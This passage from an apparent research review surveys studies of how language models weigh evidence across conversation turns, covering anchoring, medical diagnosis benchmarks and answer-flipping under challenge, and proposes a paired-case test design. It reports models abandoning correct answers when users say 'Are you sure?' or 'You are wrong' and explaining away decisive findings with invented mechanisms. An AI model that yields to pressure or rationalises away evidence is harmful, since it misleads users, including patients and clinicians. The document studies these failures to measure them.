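*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) has a cleaner standard for how much each piece of evidence should count. In its experiment, models recommend flights to simulated travellers over five rounds. In each round, the model picks one of three flights that differ in price, duration, stops and departure time, then learns which one the traveller wanted. It has to infer the traveller's preferences from these choices alone.

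There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all the sets as equally likely and updates the probability of each one after every choice. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the program and the models on 100 new groups of flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

They also asked each model directly about the traveller's preferences, such as how much the traveller cares about price on a scale of 1 to 5. They asked these questions in a separate copy of the conversation and calculated which flight the model's answers implied.

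| | Accuracy after round one | Accuracy after round five | Round five, choice calculated from stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% | – |

Most models gained little after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the exception, rising from 45 to 58 percent. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't meaningfully improve the models' behaviour.

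The last column is the closest thing in this research to a direct measurement of knowing something and not using it. Four of the five models had learned more about the traveller than their recommendations showed. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right flight 51 percent of the time, but its own stated beliefs would have led to the right one 57 percent of the time. Most of the shortfall lies elsewhere, however, since those beliefs were themselves well short of the 81 percent that the evidence allowed. (The calculation treats each preference as independent of the others, which may undersell what the models had learned.)

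This plateau isn't necessarily anchoring. Nobody gives the models a wrong idea of the traveller at the start, so they may be underweighting evidence, as people do in Tversky and Kahneman's urn problem. But unlike in the triage study, the models see their own earlier recommendations, so some models may be repeating old choices.

In a further experiment, real people took the traveller's role. The original models did well after a single round but then failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights. A model that assumes travellers are typical can satisfy most of them, but it will keep failing those with unusual tastes.

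Qiu and colleagues trained the three smallest models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistaken early guesses. The models' accuracy after five rounds rose from 37 or 38 percent to between 68 and 76 percent. Training on the correct choices instead raised it only to between 53 and 62 percent. The trained models also improved at recommending hotels and shopping products, which they hadn't seen in training. So the plateau wasn't a fixed limit of models this size, although none of the models tested is recent or was built to reason at length.

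### When the framing comes from training

A familiar pattern can act as a framing even if nobody states it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which experience with similar problems gets in the way of solving the present one.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect. In one, a patient on a blood thinner shows signs that would normally suggest a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still treated a bleed as possible. In another, where the difficulty is measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 proposed using a forehead cuff, a device that doesn't exist. About half of the questions include the option of seeking more information.

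The best models scored 48 to 52 percent, and five physicians averaged 66 percent. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The questions are also deliberately bizarre, and 20 of the 100 were answered wrongly by most of the physicians. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20. Still, the benchmark shows that models can miss a decisive detail even when all the information arrives in one message and there is no earlier turn.

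In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test the same weakness with more ordinary patients and a better control. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical, but a change in the key evidence makes a different diagnosis correct. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, he has also had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is that he has another. In the second, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

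The main measure is the trap rate, the share of pairs in which a model repeats its diagnosis of the first version for the second, where it is wrong. The rate includes only pairs where the model gets the first version right.

| Model | First version right | Both versions right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

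The changed evidence led GPT-5 to drop its original diagnosis in about 48 percent of the pairs where that diagnosis had been correct, but the model reached the new correct diagnosis in only 29 percent.

Chen and colleagues made the cases hard by selecting patients for whom the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, which helps to explain why the models also missed about half of the first versions. In the chest pain example, a doctor would order a scan rather than choose between a clot and a collapsed lung from the history alone. Still, four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1 percent of them valid.

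Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem either. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had screened the altered cases, and each case needed approval from at least two of them, so at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini must have agreed, for every pair, that the new evidence supported the new diagnosis. Yet both usually missed that diagnosis when they had to produce it themselves. However, recognising a proposed diagnosis is easier than producing one, and the proposal may sway the model judging it.

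MedEinst also sorts the errors by what happened to the decisive finding in the model's written reasoning:

- In just over 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned it.
- In 43 percent, the reasoning mentioned it but didn't analyse it enough to challenge the likeliest diagnosis.
- In 22 percent, the reasoning explained it away, sometimes with an invented mechanism.

The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the finding. But all three figures add up to 100, so they are more likely to be shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 noticed the finding but failed to use it in nearly two thirds of its errors. GPT-5 sorted the errors itself, and human experts checked only some of the sorting, with good agreement.

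The same paper proposes making the model record each finding as present, absent or not mentioned before it weighs the candidate diagnoses. With Qwen3-32B, this procedure and the evidence checks that follow it reduced the trap rate from 43.5 to 38.3 percent. Adding lessons from 853 training cases reduced it further, to 33.8 percent. Those cases came from the same source as the test, so the second reduction may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset.

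### Convincing reasoning for incomplete diagnoses

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that the model has misused the evidence. In the blood cancer study described earlier, Braitsch and colleagues scored the full reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning. The average was 8.2, and 91 percent of the scores reached the threshold for high quality. Yet across all 32 models in the study, only 49 percent of first-round diagnoses and 42 percent of third-round ones were fully correct. Models with better reasoning scores did tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), so the abstract goes too far in describing reasoning quality as decorrelated from accuracy.

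A search for specific reasoning errors, including anchoring and premature closure, found any in only 8.8 percent of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias found. Either most of the incomplete diagnoses had other causes, or the reasoning looked sound even where the model had given an early idea too much weight.

One of the leukaemia cases shows how hard it is to tell whether a model ignored a finding or never received it. Many models diagnosed a myelodysplastic syndrome (a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia) in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia by the third. They lost marks for leaving out the complex chromosome changes that put the patient in a high-risk group. Braitsch and colleagues call this a failure to integrate the molecular findings. But models obtained only about a quarter of the available information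 in that round, so some may never have received the chromosome results. An evaluator has to check that a finding was in a model's input before concluding that the model ignored it.

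## The opposite error: giving up a correct answer

Evidence that models keep wrong answers for too long doesn't show that they should change their answers more often. Suppose every case in a test of anchoring begins with a wrong diagnosis, and a later message points to the right one. A model that adopts whatever the latest message suggests would get a perfect score, but with a real patient it would drop a correct diagnosis of a clot as soon as a relative said the patient's heart failure had probably returned.

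Tests of stability often have the opposite flaw. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged six models with messages such as "Are you sure?", but analysed only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed an answer would do best.

A sound test includes cases where the model should change its answer and cases where it shouldn't, and compares the two rates:

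discrimination = P(change | change warranted) − P(change | change not warranted)

This value is 0 for a model that always changes its answer, never changes it, or changes it at random. It is 1 for a model that changes its answer exactly when it should.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in four small models, using questions on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and maths. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence. The table's last column shows the discrimination in percentage points.

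| Model | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

Qwen3-8B ranks last by corrections alone but first, by a wide margin, by the difference. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different questions, and those a model first gets wrong are probably harder. All four models' correction rates also fell by 7 to 15 points when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. The models therefore gave real evidence less weight when it seemed to come from a user, even though they also gave in to users who had no evidence.

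Reducing one error can increase the other. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, its rate of giving up right answers on the fact-checking questions fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after reading evidence also fell, by 54 points.

### Stick or switch

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and JAMA Clinical Challenges (difficult published cases). Their "stick-or-switch" method first offers the model two answers to choose from. Each later message adds another option and asks whether the model wants to stick with its answer or switch. The new option comes with no argument or finding to support it. Guo and colleagues measure three things:

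- **Positive conviction** is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct answer from the first pair and keeps it against every wrong option.
- **Negative conviction** is the same measure with the correct answer removed, so that the model should choose "none of the above" and keep it.
- **Flexibility** is how often a model that has chosen "none of the above" switches when the next message offers the correct answer. Guo and colleagues compare this with how often it switches to another wrong answer.

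The table gives results for some of the models on MedQA. The first column is accuracy with all the options in one message.

| Model | One message | Keeps correct answer to the end | Keeps "none of the above" to the end | Switches from "none" to a wrong answer | Switches from "none" to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
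| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 33.8% | 28.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 34.1% | 52.6% | 17.5% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.7% | 15.0% | 1.8% | 55.2% | 53.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 36.3% | 65.7% |

Guo and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from the first column to the second the "conversation tax". It averaged 16.4 points on MedQA, 13.5 on the JAMA cases and 17.3 on MedMCQA. GPT-5.2 lost less than three points on each. Part of the loss arises because the model has to make several correct choices in a row and can't take back a mistake. A model that makes the right choice 95 percent of the time would make four right choices in a row only 81 percent of the time.

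Three Qwen 3 models (8B, 14B and 32B) also account for much of the average loss. They kept the correct answer to the end on about 6 percent of MedQA questions and 13 percent of the others. Tossing a coin at every turn would give almost exactly the same rates, 6.25 percent for questions with five options and 12.5 percent for questions with four. This would be strange behavior for three models with quite different accuracies, especially since Ma and colleagues found Qwen3-8B the hardest of their models to talk out of a right answer. A fault in how the test handled the models' replies would produce the same numbers. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA is 7.5 points.

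The paper also reports that conversation lowers performance about twice as much for "none of the above" as for correct answers, with an average fall of 32.4 points on MedQA. This comparison is unreliable because the baseline figures are identical to those for positive conviction. They seem to be accuracy on ordinary questions, not the rate at which models choose "none of the above" when they see all the options at once. The paper says that several large models, including Llama 70B, chose it at around or below chance in that format. The final rates are still informative. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 kept the correct answer to the end 76 percent of the time but kept "none of the above" only 49 percent of the time.

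The flexibility results show why one rate isn't enough. Llama 3.1 70B accepted the correct answer almost as often as GPT-5.2 (92 versus 93 percent), but it accepted 38.5 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 4.2 percent for GPT-5.2. Llama 3.1 8B accepted far fewer wrong answers than the 70B model, but it also rejected half of the correct ones.

Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model leaves "none of the above" for right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates. They say that most models tend towards this, but on MedQA the rates are nearly equal only for the three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. A better description of the others is that they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones but accept too many of both. This gets worse on harder cases. On the JAMA questions, GPT-4o accepted 94 percent of the correct suggestions and 53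 percent of the wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 accepted 93 and 20 percent. (The paper's text gives these as MedQA figures, but its table lists them under JAMA.)

### Favouring its own answer while overreacting to disagreement

The same model can hold to some answers too firmly and give up others too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, separated the two tendencies by editing the transcript. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and recorded its answer and its confidence. The next message described another model, which they had invented, and gave its accuracy as somewhere from 50 to 100 percent. This invented model agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. They then asked Gemma for a final answer.

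Gemma's first answer stayed in the transcript in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0 percent with the first answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible.

Some of these changes are noise, because a model that can't see its first answer has to choose again and may choose differently by chance. Confidence is a better measure, because Bayes' rule gives the correct value for each combination of starting confidence and advice. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below that value, in percentage points.

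| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Adviser agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Adviser disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although the answer contained no new information. Disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.6 times the correct amount when the first answer was hidden and about twice the correct amount when it was visible. Agreement changed its confidence by roughly the correct amount.

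Suppose Gemma is 80 percent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7, which lowers the probability that Gemma is right to 63 percent. With its answer hidden, the average overreaction would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37 percent, and it would switch. With its answer visible, the overreaction would lower its confidence to about 46 percent, but seeing the answer would raise it back to about 67 percent. The two errors nearly cancel out in that case, so they would be hard to detect from the final answer alone.

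Models differ in how often they change their first answers. When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed with it, o1-preview changed its answer in 36 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 84 percent. None of the models in the experiment is recent.

The boost seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, it changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden (33 against 31 percent). This is fairly direct evidence that stating an answer makes a model more likely to keep it. However, the researchers measured how often Gemma changed the answer, not the loss of accuracy that defines a commitment effect. They also described the other model's accuracy as unknown in the new prompt, which was a reason to rely less on its answer.

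Simple copying, one possible form of contextual inertia, doesn't explain the results. When asked to pick the even number from a pair, Gemma replaced 74.5 percent of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own, but changed only 8.8 percent of the correct answers it had actually given.

The clearest unwarranted changes came after advice from an adviser with 50 percent accuracy. On a question with two options, that is no better than a coin toss, so the advice should have no effect. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden and its confidence was below 77 percent, the model switched answers more often than not.

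### How far one finding should move a diagnosis

In medicine, a new finding may make a diagnosis somewhat less likely without ruling it out. Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well candidates judge the effect of such findings. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a plan, and adds a new finding. The candidate rates the finding's effect on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), where 0 means no change.

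There is no single correct answer. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. Usually, the credit for a rating is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose ten experts consider how a swollen calf affects a diagnosis of heart failure. Six choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. A candidate then earns 1 point for −1, about 0.17 for 0, and 0.5 for −2, which is in the right direction but goes too far.

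In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these questions. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. In an earlier version with four models, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o also beat o1-preview, although o1-preview usually does better on medical benchmarks.

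The models lost marks partly by choosing the ends of the scale too often. McCoy and colleagues describe them as "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" and as failing to recognise when a finding should change nothing. According to ICT&Health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the research, the models tried to justify irrelevant details that experienced clinicians quickly ignore. Some of this may come from how the models use the scale, since a model that picks −2 where a doctor picks −1 may be assigning the same probability.

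Differences between the tasks could explain why models overreacted to single findings in script concordance questions but hardly improved as evidence came in during the triage and flight-booking studies. A script concordance question singles out one finding, and the model must judge what it changes. In a triage conversation, the findings are spread over 20 turns, and the model only has to give an urgency level. A model could easily give a finding too much weight in the first setting and too little in the second. Script concordance questions also don't give the model an earlier answer of its own to defend.

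*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scale on 194 real emergency cases, with new evidence arriving step by step. In the benchmark's current version, extended reasoning didn't bring the models' ratings closer to the physicians'. Agreement (kappa) was 0.677 without reasoning and 0.676 with it for GPT-5.2, and 0.662 and 0.652 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning mainly led Claude to make more revisions, moving a diagnosis up or down 737 times instead of 418. GPT-5.2 didn't show this increase.

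Seven of the eight models also identified the final diagnosis more often when they rated the evidence step by step than when they received it all at once. GPT-5.2 was right in 69.6 percent of cases when rating step by step and 61.3 percent when given everything at once. Receiving evidence gradually may do less harm when a model has to state what each piece changes.

### Challenges that contain no evidence

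A user who asks "Are you sure?" adds no information about the problem, so any effect on the answer must come from social pressure or from the model reconsidering. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, separated these effects from repetition. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash maths questions and then told it "You are wrong" nine times, whatever it answered. Its accuracy fell from 41 percent to a low of 29 percent. When they repeated the question instead, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points.

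They also point out that aimless switching doesn't always lower accuracy. If a model changes right answers to wrong ones at rate a per turn, and wrong answers to right ones at rate b, its accuracy drifts towards b / (a + b) wherever it starts. With rates of 10 and 5 percent, that is 33 percent, so a model that starts at 60 percent will get worse and one that starts at 10 percent will improve, which can look like self-correction. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, and gained about two points in this way.

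In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" once after each of 200 questions had very different effects on three newer models. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 174, losing two and gaining seven. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132, with ten corrections and nine new errors. *BeliefScope* (2026), which varies evidence and pressure independently, similarly warns that an average effect near zero can conceal large changes in opposite directions.

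These results don't show which models are stable in general. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged correct answers over several rounds and found nearly the reverse. Claude 4.5 gave up its answer at some point in 347 of 664 conversations and GPT-5.2 in 76 of 576, though models most often returned to the right answer later. GPT-5.2 also kept nearly all of its correct MedQA answers in the stick-or-switch test. The wording of the challenge, the type of question and the reasoning settings could all contribute to these differences. *Who Flips?* (2026) confronted seven frontier models with counterarguments. Stability varied greatly even between models with similar accuracy, and it depended more on which model faced the argument than on which model wrote it.

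### Warranted and unwarranted revision

The table sorts the results by whether the model had good reason to change its answer and whether it did. Two kinds of result are hard to place. A model that finds its own arithmetic slip after "Are you sure?" is right to change its answer, even though the user gave no evidence, so Gemini 3 Pro's seven corrections could go in either row. The script concordance results concern how much a belief shifts, and only the shifts that should have been zero belong in the table.

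| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Change warranted** | Guo and colleagues: GPT-5.2 leaves "none of the above" for the correct answer in 93% of MedQA cases. Ma and colleagues: evidence leads Llama 3.1 8B to correct 61% of its wrong answers. | Guo and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B turns down the correct answer in 50% of MedQA cases. Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B fails to correct 46% of its wrong answers after reading evidence. Kumaran and colleagues: Gemma 3 12B resists even accurate advice more when it can see its own answer. |
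| **Change not warranted** | Guo and colleagues: GPT-4o leaves "none of the above" for a wrong answer in 53% of JAMA cases. Kumaran and colleagues: Gemma 3 12B often follows an adviser no better than a coin toss. McCoy and colleagues: models shift their beliefs after irrelevant findings. He and colleagues: Gemini 1.5 Flash loses 12 points under repeated challenge. *Certainty robustness*: GPT-5.2 falls from 133 correct answers to 67. | Guo and colleagues: GPT-5.2 keeps the correct answer to the end on 90% of MedQA questions. Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B keeps 83% of its right answers under pressure. *Certainty robustness*: Gemini 3 Pro keeps 167 of its 169 correct answers. |

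## How to build a test that isolates anchoring

A model that ends a conversation with the wrong diagnosis may have given the user's framing too much weight, failed to combine findings spread over several messages, or stuck to its own first answer. The studies described so far test these causes one or two at a time. The evaluation proposed below combines parts of their designs to separate all three.

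### Writing the cases

Each case starts with a plausible framing, continues with findings that overturn it, and ends with a question. It is paired with a second case that has an identical first message but findings that support the framing, so the model should keep it. Both examples in the table are invented.

| | Medical case | Software case |
|---|---|---|
| First message | A 75-year-old with known heart failure is short of breath. It looks like a flare. | The checkout page has been timing out since this morning's update. It must be the new payment library. |
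| Findings that overturn the framing | One calf is swollen and tender. BNP is normal. The chest X-ray shows no fluid. | The timeouts began 40 minutes before the update. Pages that don't use the library time out too. The database has no free connections. |
| Findings in the twin | Both ankles are swollen. BNP is far above the patient's usual level. The X-ray shows fluid. | The timeouts began two minutes after the update. Only payment pages are affected. The database has plenty of free connections. |
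| Correct answers | Clot in the lung; in the twin, heart failure flare | Database connections; in the twin, payment library |

Cases outside medicine show whether a result depends on medical knowledge, and an evaluator can check some of their answers directly. For example, the evaluator could build the software fault into a small program and confirm that freeing database connections stops the timeouts. The closest precedents are the Python and database tasks that Laban and colleagues used, but none of those begins with a misleading report.

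Medical cases need two groups of experts. One group should read only the first message and judge whether the framing is a reasonable guess. The other should read the findings without the framing and give a probability for each diagnosis. A case qualifies if the experts in the second group independently agree that the findings point to the new diagnosis. Experts who had read the framing might anchor on it themselves, which would put the error into the answer key.

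The findings also have to be strong enough to overturn the framing even if the user's opinion deserves some weight. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, the findings left heart failure at odds of 1 to 6. If the doctor's label added evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would be 1 to 2, and a clot would still be the better answer.

How much weight the opinion deserves depends on who gives it. *ROUNDS* (2026) gives models a fixed series of findings over several turns, then attributes the same wrong diagnosis to either a clinician or a lay person. An evaluator could vary the source of the first message in the same way. *ROUNDS* also varies how many members of a five-clinician panel support each diagnosis. Accuracy rose as more of the panel supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same. Since the number of opinions can change the answer, the framing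 should appear exactly once in every condition that includes it.

The nearly identical pairs of cases in MedEinst are a useful example for building matched test cases. Chen and colleagues had physicians answer seven yes-or-no questions about each pair in a sample, including whether the edit was minimal and whether it left artificial patterns. If the findings in misleading cases were always longer or oddly worded, a model could pick out those cases without weighing the evidence.

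The twins show when a remedy only makes a model revise its first interpretation more often. Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy on the misleading cases from 70 to 80 percent but lowers it on the twins from 95 to 80 percent. Average accuracy would fall from 82.5 to 80 percent, but a test without the twins would show a ten-point improvement.

### Four ways of presenting the same case

Every case goes through four conditions, or arms, each in a new conversation.

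| Arm | What the model receives | When it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the findings in one message, without the framing | Once, at the end |
| B | The framing followed by the same findings, in one message | Once, at the end |
| C | The framing, then one finding per message | Once, at the end |
| D | The same messages as C | After the framing, and again at the end |

Arm A still includes the facts in the first message, such as the patient's age and known heart failure, but leaves out the remark that it looks like a flare. All four arms use the same sentences in the same order and end with the same question. Only the answer to that question counts towards accuracy.

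In arm C, many models would volunteer a diagnosis after the first message, turning the conversation into arm D. The evaluator can prevent this by writing the model's intermediate replies, each a short acknowledgement such as "Noted." Arm D uses the same acknowledgements after the model's first answer. The first message in arms C and D should also say what the final question will be. Otherwise the model would have this information from the start in only one of the arms. This was a problem when Fang and colleagues compared asking the question first with asking it last.

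In arm D, the evaluator should ask for a diagnosis with a short explanation and a plan, as a real user might get, because the model may abandon a bare label more easily. If the model reasons before answering, the evaluator also has to decide whether to send that reasoning back with later messages, and apply the same choice to every case.

The test is fairly cheap to run. Arms A, B and C take one request each and arm D takes two, so ten runs of 200 cases and their 200 twins take 20,000 requests.

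### What the differences mean

The accuracies below are invented, and cover only the cases in which the framing is wrong.

| Arm | Accuracy | Loss from the previous arm | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | – |
| B | 86% | 4 points | Adding the framing |
| C | 82% | 4 points | Spreading the findings over turns |
| D | 70% | 12 points | Stating an early answer |

The last loss is the commitment effect, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points lost between arms A and D in this example. Researchers who ran only those two arms would find the same 20-point loss and might attribute it to the misleading user. But a product that kept the model from diagnosing too early could recover more than half of the loss without any change in what users write.

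The loss from B to C is harder to interpret, because spreading the findings over several turns may lower accuracy more when there is a framing. A fifth arm would test this by presenting the findings over turns without the framing. Suppose its accuracy were 89 percent. Spreading out the findings would then lower accuracy by one point without the framing and by four points with it. Equivalently, the framing would lower accuracy by four points in a single message and by seven in a conversation.

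In arm D, unlike arm C, the model answers early and then reads its answer at every later step, and either difference could contribute to the commitment effect. To separate them, the evaluator could let the model answer and then hide its reply, as Kumaran and colleagues did, in this case by replacing it with "Noted." If accuracy returned to 82 percent, the harm would come from having the answer in the transcript. Another variant could keep the answer but attribute it to someone else. This ended Gemma 3 12B's preference for its own answer, but it may not work with newer models or longer answers.

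In some arm D conversations, the model will reject the framing straight away and answer "clot". These cases should stay in the main comparison, even though the model never committed to the wrong diagnosis. They are probably among the easier ones, so dropping them from arm D alone would make its results look worse than arm C's. To study commitment to the wrong answer specifically, the evaluator can write that answer into the transcript for every case, but the test then uses words that the model didn't generate.

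### How sure to be of a difference

Every case goes through both arms, so the evaluator can compare the arms case by case. Here is one way 200 cases could produce the invented accuracies of 82 and 70 percent.

| | Right in D | Wrong in D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in C | 134 | 30 | 164 |
| Wrong in C | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model lost 30 cases by answering early and gained 6, a net loss of 24 out of 200, or 12 points. The other 164 cases came out the same in both arms. With b cases lost, c gained and n in total, the standard error of the difference is:

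SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(36 − 24² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.029

The standard error is about 2.9 points with the paired design, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18 points. If the two arms had used different sets of 200 cases, the standard error would have been about 4.2 points, and matching the paired design's precision would have taken about 430 cases per arm.

Two hundred cases are too few to detect the smaller effects reliably. If the framing lost 16 cases and gained 8 between arms A and B, the difference would be 4 points with a standard error of 2.4, and the confidence interval would include zero. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 580 cases.

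Running each case several times helps, because models often give different answers to the same conversation. Ten runs each of 200 cases still provide at most 200 independent results, so the evaluator should average the runs of each case first and then compare the averages. Similar cases aren't independent either. If 30 of the 200 cases contrast heart failure with a clot, a model that is bad at this distinction will fail many of them.

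For one experiment in *CLIMB*, a benchmark of patients with several diseases at once, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used 121 patients who represented only 21 pairs of diseases, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the pairs instead of the patients. They also fixed the main outcome and the analysis before the full run, which stops researchers from picking the most striking of many comparisons afterwards.

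Selecting cases by the model's own success can create a false effect. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each case on each try. If the evaluator keeps only the cases it solved in arm A, accuracy in that arm becomes 100 percent by construction. A second run of arm A on the same cases would score about 90 percent, an apparent loss of ten points with no change in the conditions. It is safer to keep every case, or to select cases using a separate run that is left out of the results.

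### Measuring whether the model absorbs a finding

Accuracy shows how often the framing determines the model's answer, but not how the model interprets each finding. A test can measure this by having the model rate each finding as it arrives, as doctors did in the experiments on information distortion. For example, the model can answer "How far does this finding favour heart failure or a clot?" on a scale from −10 (strongly favours a clot) to +10 (strongly favours heart failure). It gives each rating in a separate copy of the conversation.

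The model rates each finding a second time in a conversation without the framing. This second conversation should include the same earlier findings, because they can legitimately change how much a new finding matters. For example, a clear X-ray adds less after a normal BNP than it would alone, and comparing its rating with one made in isolation would mistake that difference for distortion. The ratings below are invented.

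| Finding | Without the framing | With the framing | Shift towards heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen, tender calf | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| Normal BNP | −7 | −6 | 1 |
| Clear chest X-ray | −4 | −1 | 3 |

The average shift is 2.7 points. The model still treats every finding as evidence for a clot, but it gives the calf and X-ray findings much less weight than it would without the framing. The evaluator should also measure the shift for the twins. If the framing also makes findings that support heart failure look stronger, the bias works in both directions.

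Script concordance tests are a good source of wording for these questions, but their five-point scale is less suitable because models overuse its ends. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, a news report on the study that showed this, attributes the models' poor scores to overconfidence. A model that rated a finding −2 both with and without the framing would show no shift, even if the framing had weakened its reading of the finding. A wider scale leaves more room for such shifts to appear, and comparing the same model's ratings with and without the framing reduces the effect of any general tendency toward extreme ratings.

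Comparing the ratings in arms C and D helps show whether stating an early answer changes how the model interprets the findings. If the model rates the findings the same way in both arms but is 12 points less accurate in D, its interpretation hasn't changed, but it isn't acting on its own ratings. Hiding the old answer or asking for a fresh decision might then help. If the ratings in D lean further towards heart failure, the early answer has changed the model's interpretation, and it might help to have the model assess each finding before it sees the framing.

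For open-weight models, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer at each turn is a finer measure than its final choice. Srirag and colleagues used this measure in their triage study, and Kumaran and colleagues read a model's confidence from its answer probabilities without adding anything to the conversation. They couldn't do this for o1-preview because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities.

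The model's final explanation is a second source of evidence. Coders can put its treatment of each finding into one of three categories:

- **Using:** the finding changes the argument. For example, the model writes that a normal BNP makes a flare unlikely and that it will look for another cause.
- **Ignoring:** the model leaves the finding out, or lists it without drawing anything from it.
- **Explaining away:** the model gives a reason why the finding doesn't count, such as that obesity can lower BNP.

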